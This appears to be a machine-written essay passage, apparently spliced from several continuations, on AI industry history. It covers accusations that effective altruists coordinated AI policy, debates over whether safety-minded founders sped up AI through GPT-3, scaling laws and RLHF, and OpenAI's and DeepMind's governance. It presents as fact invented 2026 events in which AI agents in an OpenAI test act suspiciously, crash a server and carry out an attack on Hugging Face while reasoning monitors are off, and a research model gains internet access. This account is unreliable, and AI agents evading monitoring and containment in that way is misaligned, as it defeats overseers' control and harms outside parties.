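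Together these points almost rule out the idea that executives invented the danger to sell software. They are much weaker against Andreessen's original argument, because his Baptists believe what they preach. A person can hold a belief for years before it becomes profitable, and can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Someone who sincerely thinks that only careful companies should build powerful AI will naturally favour rules that his own company can meet and others can't. He may not notice that this makes him rich, just as the students in Babcock's experiment didn't notice that they were favouring their own side.

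The motives of people who argue about AI don't show whether it is dangerous. If a financial interest discredited a warning, it would equally discredit reassurance from Andreessen, who invests in AI, or Huang, who sells AI chips.

### What the money proves

Effective altruists have paid for influence over AI policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. People who want more caution also object to the movement's money, but for the opposite reason. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) worries that the money has made the movement too friendly to the AI companies.

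The fullest case that there was a coordinated campaign is *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. Wang starts with the attack on Hugging Face, which the two companies disclosed on 21 July. Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican introduced bills in Congress. Both men's election campaigns had received donations linked to Anthropic. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

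Wang traces both groups to effective altruist money or institutions. Before joining Guidelight, Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. He also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. His colleague Steven Adler donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn partly finances.

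These links are real, but they don't establish that anyone planned the events. Hedley joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed. Adler is unlikely to be acting for Anthropic, since he told Nolan how dangerous many researchers consider the company. Hedley's role does suggest forethought, but of a kind that is common among lobbyists and that Alexander also describes: he has argued for cooperation between AI companies since 2017, and an accident gave him an audience.

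Wang's method can also connect almost any two people. For example, Peter Thiel helped found both the Stanford Review and Palantir, so one could link Wang's article to Sankar's essay through him, but that link would prove nothing about why Wang wrote the article.

Other accusations have even less evidence behind them. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* asserts that Coxon "clearly arrived at Anthropic with the idea of quitting in mind", and its main evidence is that he hadn't been there long. A short stay is equally consistent with his own account, that Anthropic disappointed him. The researcher Parker Thayer noticed that accounts of people who fear AI shared Coxon's post within minutes, as one would also expect if they agreed with him. Thayer saw a well-funded operation to "regulate AI into oblivion", and pointed out that Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund some of the campaigners,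 are investors in Anthropic. But regulation that destroyed the industry would destroy their investment too, so the profit motive makes sense only if they want rules that Anthropic would survive.

The accelerationists also have a network of unelected donors. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, Lonsdale and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who oppose strict AI regulation.

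## Did safety-minded founders and funders speed up AI?

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported the research programme AI Safety Camp, thinks people who wanted to make AI safe are a large part of the reason it came so soon. In 2025 he looked at eight OpenAI researchers who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic, and argued that they had acted as "moderate accelerationists". One reader objected that "accelerationist" suggests people like Marc Andreessen, but Ellen was describing the effect of the researchers' work, whatever they believed.

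If he is right, acceleration counts for a lot when weighed against a careful company's influence. But how much the founders sped AI up depends on how soon someone else would have done the same thing. If a rival would have done it three months later, the founders sped AI up by about three months, however famous the result.

### Warnings that attracted builders

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent about two decades warning people about AGI, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

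Altman is a good witness to OpenAI's founding because he was there. The timing of Thiel's investment in DeepMind suggests that, without Yudkowsky's introduction, the company might have had to wait only about two years for investors. According to the *Book Review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because AI was an unfashionable bet, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and mainstream.

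The field as a whole would probably have lost less time. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network they had trained on two gaming graphics cards, and Google bought their company the following year. Yudkowsky's circle played no part in that breakthrough. Some of his admirers add that without him, finance firms or careless technology giants would have led the way to AGI, but that claim is about who builds AGI and doesn't refute the argument that he sped up its development.

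### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The next year Alec Radford at OpenAI used it to build GPT-1, which few people noticed. Amodei's safety researchers were teaching AI systems to follow human preferences, and he wanted a bigger model so that people could talk to it about their values. His group and Radford's trained larger and larger models, and in February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

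GPT-3 was a much bigger jump. Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them on one model. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by the blogger henryaj, quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that many colleagues doubted it would work and some wanted to go more gradually. By Hao's account, Amodei thought OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and then hold the result back, so that careful people would have time to make it safe. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and offered access to outside developers in June.

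The lead was meant to gain time, but the results also showed everyone else what to build. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models in response to GPT-3. Hassabis and his colleagues had dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force, and the *Book Review* says they fell behind for a while as a result. Ellen guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed, and he attributes much of that to Amodei's group.

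He also says that no other company was prepared to train models on text at this scale. The record of 2019 and early 2020 counts against that:

| Date | Developer | Model | Parameters (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.5 |
| August 2019 | Nvidia | Megatron-LM | 8.3 |
| October 2019 | Google | T5 | 11 |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Turing-NLG | 17 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 |

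In the year after GPT-2, other developers increased the size of the largest language model about elevenfold. At that pace, one of them would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, by the end of 2020.

Eight months is probably too low, because these companies were partly reacting to OpenAI. Nvidia had GPT-2 to imitate, Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and DeepMind had seen GPT-3. Nobody knows how fast they would have moved if GPT-2 had never existed. But a few years looks high for the technology itself, because Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and didn't release it to the public, mostly because it was unwilling to.

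Withholding a model did little to keep others from building it once they knew how. OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 private for nine months because it feared misuse. Six months into that period, two recent graduates of Brown University built their own version from the published description, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020 a group at OpenAI published a paper on how language models improve as they grow. Four of its authors, including Amodei and Jared Kaplan, later co-founded Anthropic. They measured a model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that it falls as a power of the computing power C that goes into training:

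loss ∝ C^−0.05

Ten times as much computing cuts the loss by 11 per cent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). This pattern held over such a wide range that a company could roughly predict how well a very expensive model would perform before paying for it. henryaj argues that nobody would have been willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars without this knowledge, which he calls "essential for building the dangerous thing". He admits that it might all have happened anyway.

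There is some evidence that scaling laws would have become known without OpenAI's 2020 paper, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported similar laws for language, speech and images in December 2017, more than two years earlier. OpenAI's paper also contained an expensive mistake, since it encouraged companies to build models that were too large for the amount of text they learned from. DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with a model that was a quarter the size of its earlier model Gopher but performed better with the same amount of computing. So the paper probably increased spending more than it sped up progress. Still, Ellen fairly asks why people who wanted more time for safety would publish it at all.

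### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a harder case, because it began as safety research and then helped to sell chatbots. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published the method in 2017 with colleagues including Amodei and researchers at DeepMind. People watch two short clips of an AI system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns from their choices to predict what people will prefer, and developers train the first system to score well by those predictions. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the system did, which made it practical to teach a machine a goal that nobody could write down as a formula, such as doing a good backflip.

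Customers also like models trained to do what people prefer. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. ChatGPT, which was trained with the same method, came out that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

Christiano still defends the work. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems of alignment until they have tried the basic solution and seen how it fails. Training on human ratings teaches a model to do what looks good to the raters, which may not be what is good, and he hoped to find methods that would fix this. He expected companies to adopt human feedback sooner or later in any case. His "wild guess" was that his work on it and on early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per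 cent between 2017 and 2020, and so brought powerful AI forward by a few days. (As a check, 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.)

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this estimate was far too low. He said that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to AI investment, or 2 to 5 per cent of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano thought an increase of this size might hasten AGI by a week or two, and put the whole effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most investment does, and estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

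They also disagreed about whether ChatGPT had needed training on human feedback. Christiano thought that training on good sample conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that the public was mainly reacting to a free, convenient chat window. Habryka offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a counterexample, since it threatened and insulted users in February 2023 and apparently hadn't had the same training. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

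Christiano's case would be much stronger if other companies had invented the method independently. But DeepMind's main chatbot of this kind, Sparrow, came from a team that included Geoffrey Irving, who had done similar work at OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI. Christiano is also judging his own work. He concedes that the more serious charge against safety-minded people at OpenAI is that they helped to train large language models at all.

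### Does an earlier start mean an earlier finish?

Ellen's few years and Habryka's few weeks conflict less than they seem to, because Ellen was estimating when a chatbot would have appeared, while Habryka was estimating when AGI will appear. Bringing the boom forward by a year needn't bring AGI forward by a year. Chips get cheaper even when nobody is training large models, so a boom that starts later can go faster. People in the field call this a hardware overhang.

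Suppose that AGI needs a fixed amount of computing power, that each dollar buys 40 per cent more of it every year, and that spending triples every year once the boom begins. Delaying the boom by a year then delays AGI by

ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 1.4) = 0.77 years

or about nine months. The other three months come out of the period between the boom and AGI, when researchers have strong models to study. Christiano thinks such time is so valuable that losing it would outweigh all the extra safety work people could have done with a slower start. A reader who debated with Ellen agreed that GPT-3 had hastened AI with no direct safety benefit, but was glad it came early for the same reason.

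Ellen replies that the boom made chips improve faster, because Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia expanded production to fill them. If most of the progress in chips depends on demand from AI companies, the delay in AGI is close to a year and the argument from overhang is much weaker. Ellen also points out that the overhang argument is convenient for anyone who wants to go fast. The argument can't reduce an estimate of years to one of weeks, because most of the gap between those estimates comes from disagreement about whether others would have done the same work.

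### Anthropic as a competitor

Anthropic could have started the AI boom by releasing the first Claude in spring 2022, but it held the model back. If Claude would have caused the same sensation as ChatGPT did that November, waiting delayed the race by about half a year. This is the clearest case in this history of a safety-minded company giving up a commercial advantage to slow AI development.

The delay lasted only until someone else acted, and Anthropic's existence may have shortened it. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

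After that Anthropic competed openly. In 2023 it pitched investors a $1 billion plan to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It was early to offer a model that could take in a whole book at once and, in October 2024, one that could operate a computer. Ellen accepts that none of these was a major advance over existing models, and that Anthropic released its models less recklessly than OpenAI. Each step probably sped up AI only a little by itself. The larger effect may have been on OpenAI and Google, which had one more strong rival to keep up with.

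An Anthropic employee who read Ellen's essay called it one-sided, said many of its factual claims were wrong, and didn't consider Hao a reliable source on the company. The employee gave few details, so this is only a reason to treat Hao's account with some care. A better objection, from another reader and from Karnofsky, is that a boycott by everyone who fears AI would mostly leave the work to people who don't.

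### Twice as fast inside Anthropic

By 2026 Anthropic's models were helping to build their successors. In November, two months after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its evaluators had spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the rate were really 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

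The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, though other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before without help from AI.

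Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could have suggested a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

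This is strong evidence that Anthropic is moving fast, but it doesn't show how much later powerful AI would arrive without Anthropic. METR compared the company with its own past, whereas testing Ellen's charge requires a comparison with a world where the founders never started Anthropic. In that world, much of its staff, computing power and investment would have gone to other developers.

Suppose Anthropic leads and its nearest rival is three months behind. If Anthropic had never existed and the rival had kept the same pace, the most capable AI would arrive three months later. With the same three-month gap, the delay would be the same however fast Anthropic is moving now. It would be longer if the rival is fast only because it is chasing or copying Anthropic, and shorter if the rival would have hired Anthropic's engineers.

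When METR included every developer's models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. We can't tell from either explanation what those developers would have done without Anthropic.

METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the people at Anthropic had published the scaling laws in 2020. The secrecy makes Anthropic's speed less dangerous if it keeps rivals from catching up, but it also prevents the public from checking METR's conclusion.

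### Szilard's two plans

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and could power a bomb. He patented the idea, kept it quiet and later urged other physicists not to publish their results. When he came to believe that Germany was working on a bomb, he pressed the American government to build one first. henryaj thinks that AI's pioneers should also have started with secrecy "instead of going straight to the second" plan of building the technology before a rival did, because it isn't obvious that anybody else wanted to spend millions on training language models.

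But Szilard's first plan, secrecy, failed. In the spring of 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to withhold its measurements, and its papers helped alert physicists in Germany. Secrecy would have worked better for OpenAI in 2018, when fewer people were looking for the same thing, than in 2020, when Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were already building large models. Szilard's second plan was also flawed because, like Rotblat, he had overestimated the German project, which never came close to a bomb.

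### How to tell "caused" from "arrived first"

The best evidence would be rivals' plans from before they learned of GPT-3. If Google's budget for early 2020 already included a model of that size, OpenAI merely built one first. If Google added one only that summer, GPT-3 was probably the reason. Hao's interviews suggest that GPT-3 did change DeepMind's plans. They also suggest that it wasn't enough to move Google as a whole, since Jeff Dean, then its head of research, couldn't get his colleagues to pool their computing for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them.

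Lawsuits sometimes make such documents public. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an email from the Musk trial that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability [the start-up Stability AI] or someone else does". He expected this to discourage similar releases and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. Meta produced a model of this kind within five months, so he was right that others were close. But the email is only evidence of what Altman believed about his rivals, and like Szilard, he could have been wrong about how close they were.

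Independent discovery suggests that an advance would have happened anyway. Baidu's work is evidence of this for the scaling laws, but there is less such evidence for training chatbots from human feedback, because nearly everyone who did this at scale before ChatGPT had learned the method from the same few people. A sudden change of course by rivals suggests instead that a release did speed up AI. Google declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, after keeping its own chatbots from the public for nearly three years, and that timing is hard to explain unless ChatGPT caused it.

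Most of the relevant records from 2022 onward are still private. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena what Anthropic knows, including the full version of METR's report. Congress would also need OpenAI's and Google's records to measure Anthropic's counterfactual impact, because only those could show how much of those companies' speed was a response to Anthropic.

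## What became of the founding promises at DeepMind and OpenAI

We can compare what DeepMind and OpenAI promised with what they did, even though we can't know how the past decade would have gone without the two companies. The founders of both feared that an ordinary company would put profit first once it had a very powerful AI system. DeepMind's founders tried to prevent this through an agreement with the company's buyer, and OpenAI's founders tried to prevent it by setting up a non-profit.

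### DeepMind's bargain with Google

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in January 2014 on the condition that Google would not use their technology for military purposes and would set up an ethics board. Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that the two sides had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which would put any AGI DeepMind built under the board's control.

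Google never said who sat on the board. Musk hosted a board meeting at SpaceX in August 2015, and by most accounts the board never met again. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Musk left convinced that Google would accept no limit on its power. But Musk and Altman had been discussing a rival laboratory since May, so Google also had a good reason not to reconvene a board that included Musk.

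The founders also tried to win legal independence. One idea was to make DeepMind a company limited by guarantee, a British structure without shareholders that many charities use. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks after several years. Google could refuse because DeepMind depended on it to cover its losses, which were £477 million in 2019 alone. If the founders had left, they would have had to leave behind their code and the computers they needed. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge.

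DeepMind's smaller promise about patient data fared slightly better. In 2016 the company said it would never link hospital patients' records to Google accounts or products, and it appointed outside reviewers to oversee its health work. In 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health team, and the review panel closed. No public evidence shows that Google linked the records, but outsiders lost one way to check.

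The promise about weapons lasted longer. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon, the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. DeepMind's three founders signed a separate pledge that year never to help build lethal autonomous weapons. By May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees were asking Google to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google deleted the weapons clause from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security.

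Hassabis lost the fights over the ethics board and independence to a much stronger owner, but he signed the new position on weapons himself. He may have sincerely changed his mind as the world became more dangerous. Google deleted the weapons ban from its published principles, so it can now sell AI for weapons without breaking them. The deletion doesn't prove that DeepMind's models guide weapons, and it didn't cancel the founders' personal pledge.

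### What OpenAI meant by "open"

OpenAI's founders began with more protection because they set up a non-profit, which has no shareholders to satisfy. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) quoted its original certificate of incorporation, which committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In 2020 it changed this to a promise to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit, which a company can do by selling access to a chatbot.

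The founders read "open" loosely from the beginning, though the public had heard a simpler promise. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to the other founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered, "Yup." There were good safety reasons for becoming less open, and Open Philanthropy was relieved by the change in 2017.

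OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its April 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and would start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

The clause was a serious attempt to avoid the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues had modelled. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough for the clause to apply. If two leading companies each consider themselves the more careful one, neither will step aside. OpenAI still has the charter, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of the company's critics, is asking what OpenAI has done to prepare to use the clause. Page Hedley, the lawyer Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017, helped to organise the coalition.

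### Did the mission need investors?

OpenAI defends its turn to investors by arguing that its mission needed more money than donors would give. The figures support this. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, but OpenAI received only about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020. DeepMind lost more than four times that amount in 2019 alone.

Musk was one of OpenAI's largest donors. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard his lawsuit against OpenAI, put his gifts at about $38 million. They included payments of $5 million a quarter and $12.7 million for office rent. The Republic gives a figure of $40 million plus four Tesla cars, and Fortune (2025) reports that Musk's lawyer said about $45 million.

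By the court's figure, Musk gave 29 per cent of the donations OpenAI received in those five years. If Open Philanthropy paid its $30 million on schedule, it gave another 23 per cent, although that sum was small compared with the $1 billion of pledges. In that case, two funders who feared AI supplied about half of the money.

Musk agreed that donations weren't enough. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would pay for it. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

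In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed limit, which was 100 times their money for the first of them, and the non-profit would receive what was left. OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft's limits, which Gonzalez Rogers listed, were lower at first:

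| Year | Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from January 2025 | 6, then rising |

A cap that rises by 20 per cent a year doubles in less than four years. The 2023 cap would have reached about $372 billion by January 2034. Few investments grow that fast for long, so the cap might never have cost Microsoft anything.

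The need for capital is a strong defence of OpenAI's decision to accept investors in 2019. It is a weaker defence of removing the profit caps, because Microsoft invested $13 billion while they were in place. However, in 2025 SoftBank reserved the right to halve a $40 billion investment if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year, so by then the old structure was probably costing OpenAI money. The defence also assumes that OpenAI had to stay among the leaders, but its charter allowed it to achieve its mission by helping someone else.

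### What the emails and the diary revealed

Musk sued in 2024. The judge dismissed many of his 26 claims before the trial, and only two against OpenAI and its founders reached the jury. He accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust by using his gifts to an open-source non-profit to build a closed, profit-seeking company. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had spent his money "exactly as intended" (Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026)).

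The case made public the founders' private papers, which are better evidence of their motives than a mission statement. In 2015 the founders had agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a foundation should own the technology. By September 2017 they were arguing about money and control. Musk told the others to leave or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" for funding their start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

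Brockman wrote in his diary that September, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He thought converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", but days later he added, "it would be nice to be making the billions". By the time of the trial, his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

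The context helps Brockman a little. Sutskever had warned Musk in September 2017 that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". According to OPB, Altman testified that they had founded OpenAI partly to keep any single person, however well-meaning, from controlling AGI. OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary 16 months after the diary entry. Altman had sent Musk its draft terms in August 2018 and got no answer. Gonzalez Rogers also set out this evidence before the trial, when the law required her to read it in Musk's favour.

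Even so, the diary is hard to reconcile with a purely charitable motive. The founders seem to have cared about the mission and feared Musk's control of it, but at least one of them also wanted to become very rich. As early as March 2018, when Altman described a commercial plan to Microsoft, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether the big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had meant to fund "a closed, for profit thing".

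In May 2026 the advisory jury and Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, which implies that he knew or should have known about the alleged wrong by August 2021. This weakens his claim that OpenAI hid its transformation from him. But neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or even on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that in 2025 the judge called the trust question "a toss-up". She also kept most argument about AI safety out of the trial.

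Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The judge expected him to struggle on appeal because the date by which he should have known is a question of fact, Goldman reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, two law scholars conclude that relying on private individuals is a poor way to enforce a non-profit's purpose. Musk, for example, owned a competing AI company and would have gained from OpenAI's defeat.

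### Five days in November 2023

The non-profit's directors had already tried to enforce the mission themselves. On 17 November 2023 four of the six dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left the board, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. The other two were Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive.

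Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides. When Altman returned, D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat on the board.

During the crisis the board also asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. This is the closest OpenAI has come to helping a rival instead of racing it, but the directors were looking for a way out of the crisis and didn't invoke the charter.

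The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run a company whose staff were about to leave. It also explained so little that employees had no reason to take its side. Toner said months later that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. A law firm's review concluded that a loss of trust, not concern about product safety, had caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

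The outcome was bad for Open Philanthropy's 2017 plan, though it wasn't simply a victory of profit over safety. The grant was meant to buy influence through a seat on the board, but a director from the same circle lost her seat when she used the board's strongest power.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new team under Sutskever and Jan Leike would use it over four years. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to supplying the promised 20 per cent.

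The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that power had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 per cent of the 2026 amount. OpenAI chose the figure itself, so it can't blame a donor's misunderstanding or an old structure. The most likely explanation is that its products needed the same chips.

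### Who controls OpenAI now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would have lost control of the subsidiary. Former employees and other critics objected, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

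The restructuring took effect in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI stresses that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and that the mission is the same. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In decisions about safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A Foundation committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general won these and other terms in negotiation.

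The profit caps disappeared, and the Foundation received shares instead. It now owns about 22.5 per cent of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion. Under the 2019 terms, investors would have taken at least the first $250 billion of profit before the non-profit received the rest. A simplified comparison, which ignores the higher caps in later deals, shows what changed:

| Total eventually paid out | Non-profit's share with a $250 billion cap | Non-profit's share with 22.5 per cent of the shares |
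| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion | $50 billion | $67.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $225 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $2.25 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but much worse if AGI makes it the richest company in history, which is the case the founders designed the cap for.

The Foundation's control also depends on who runs it. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain pointed out that every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of two newer directors to both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. Since then Paul Christiano, who pioneered training from human feedback, has joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends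 the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment adds expertise and independence, but the committee has no publicly known staff of its own.

### The pauses and a resignation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first hard test of this arrangement. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity by AI agents to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, without running the monitors that read the agents' reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about any of this before the attack.

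OpenAI responded by slowing down. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, partly because a new model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "critical". The company had promised in April 2025 to work out safeguards for such models before any reached that level, but it hadn't done so. It also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

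In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also said it had introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use. Staff must now review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

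These measures are the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that investors haven't displaced its mission, because a leading company loses time and money when it pauses, but not when it publishes a mission statement. However, both pauses came after containment failed, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. A company that cared only about profit might also pause for a few days to avoid another embarrassing attack. A longer pause before anything had gone wrong would be stronger evidence.

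David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson's judgement deserves more weight than an ordinary employee's because he was well placed to compare what the company published with what its staff knew. Even if he is right, the new controls could be real improvements, because a company can strengthen containment much faster than it can change which warnings its managers listen to.

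Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the safety committee had formally asked for two releases to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody had resisted. OpenAI hasn't said which models these were or how long they waited, so the delays may have had little effect on its business. The committee has yet to publicly defy OpenAI's managers, employees and investors by blocking a release they badly wanted, as the old board did by dismissing a chief executive they wanted to keep.

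## Anthropic from its founding to its stock market listing

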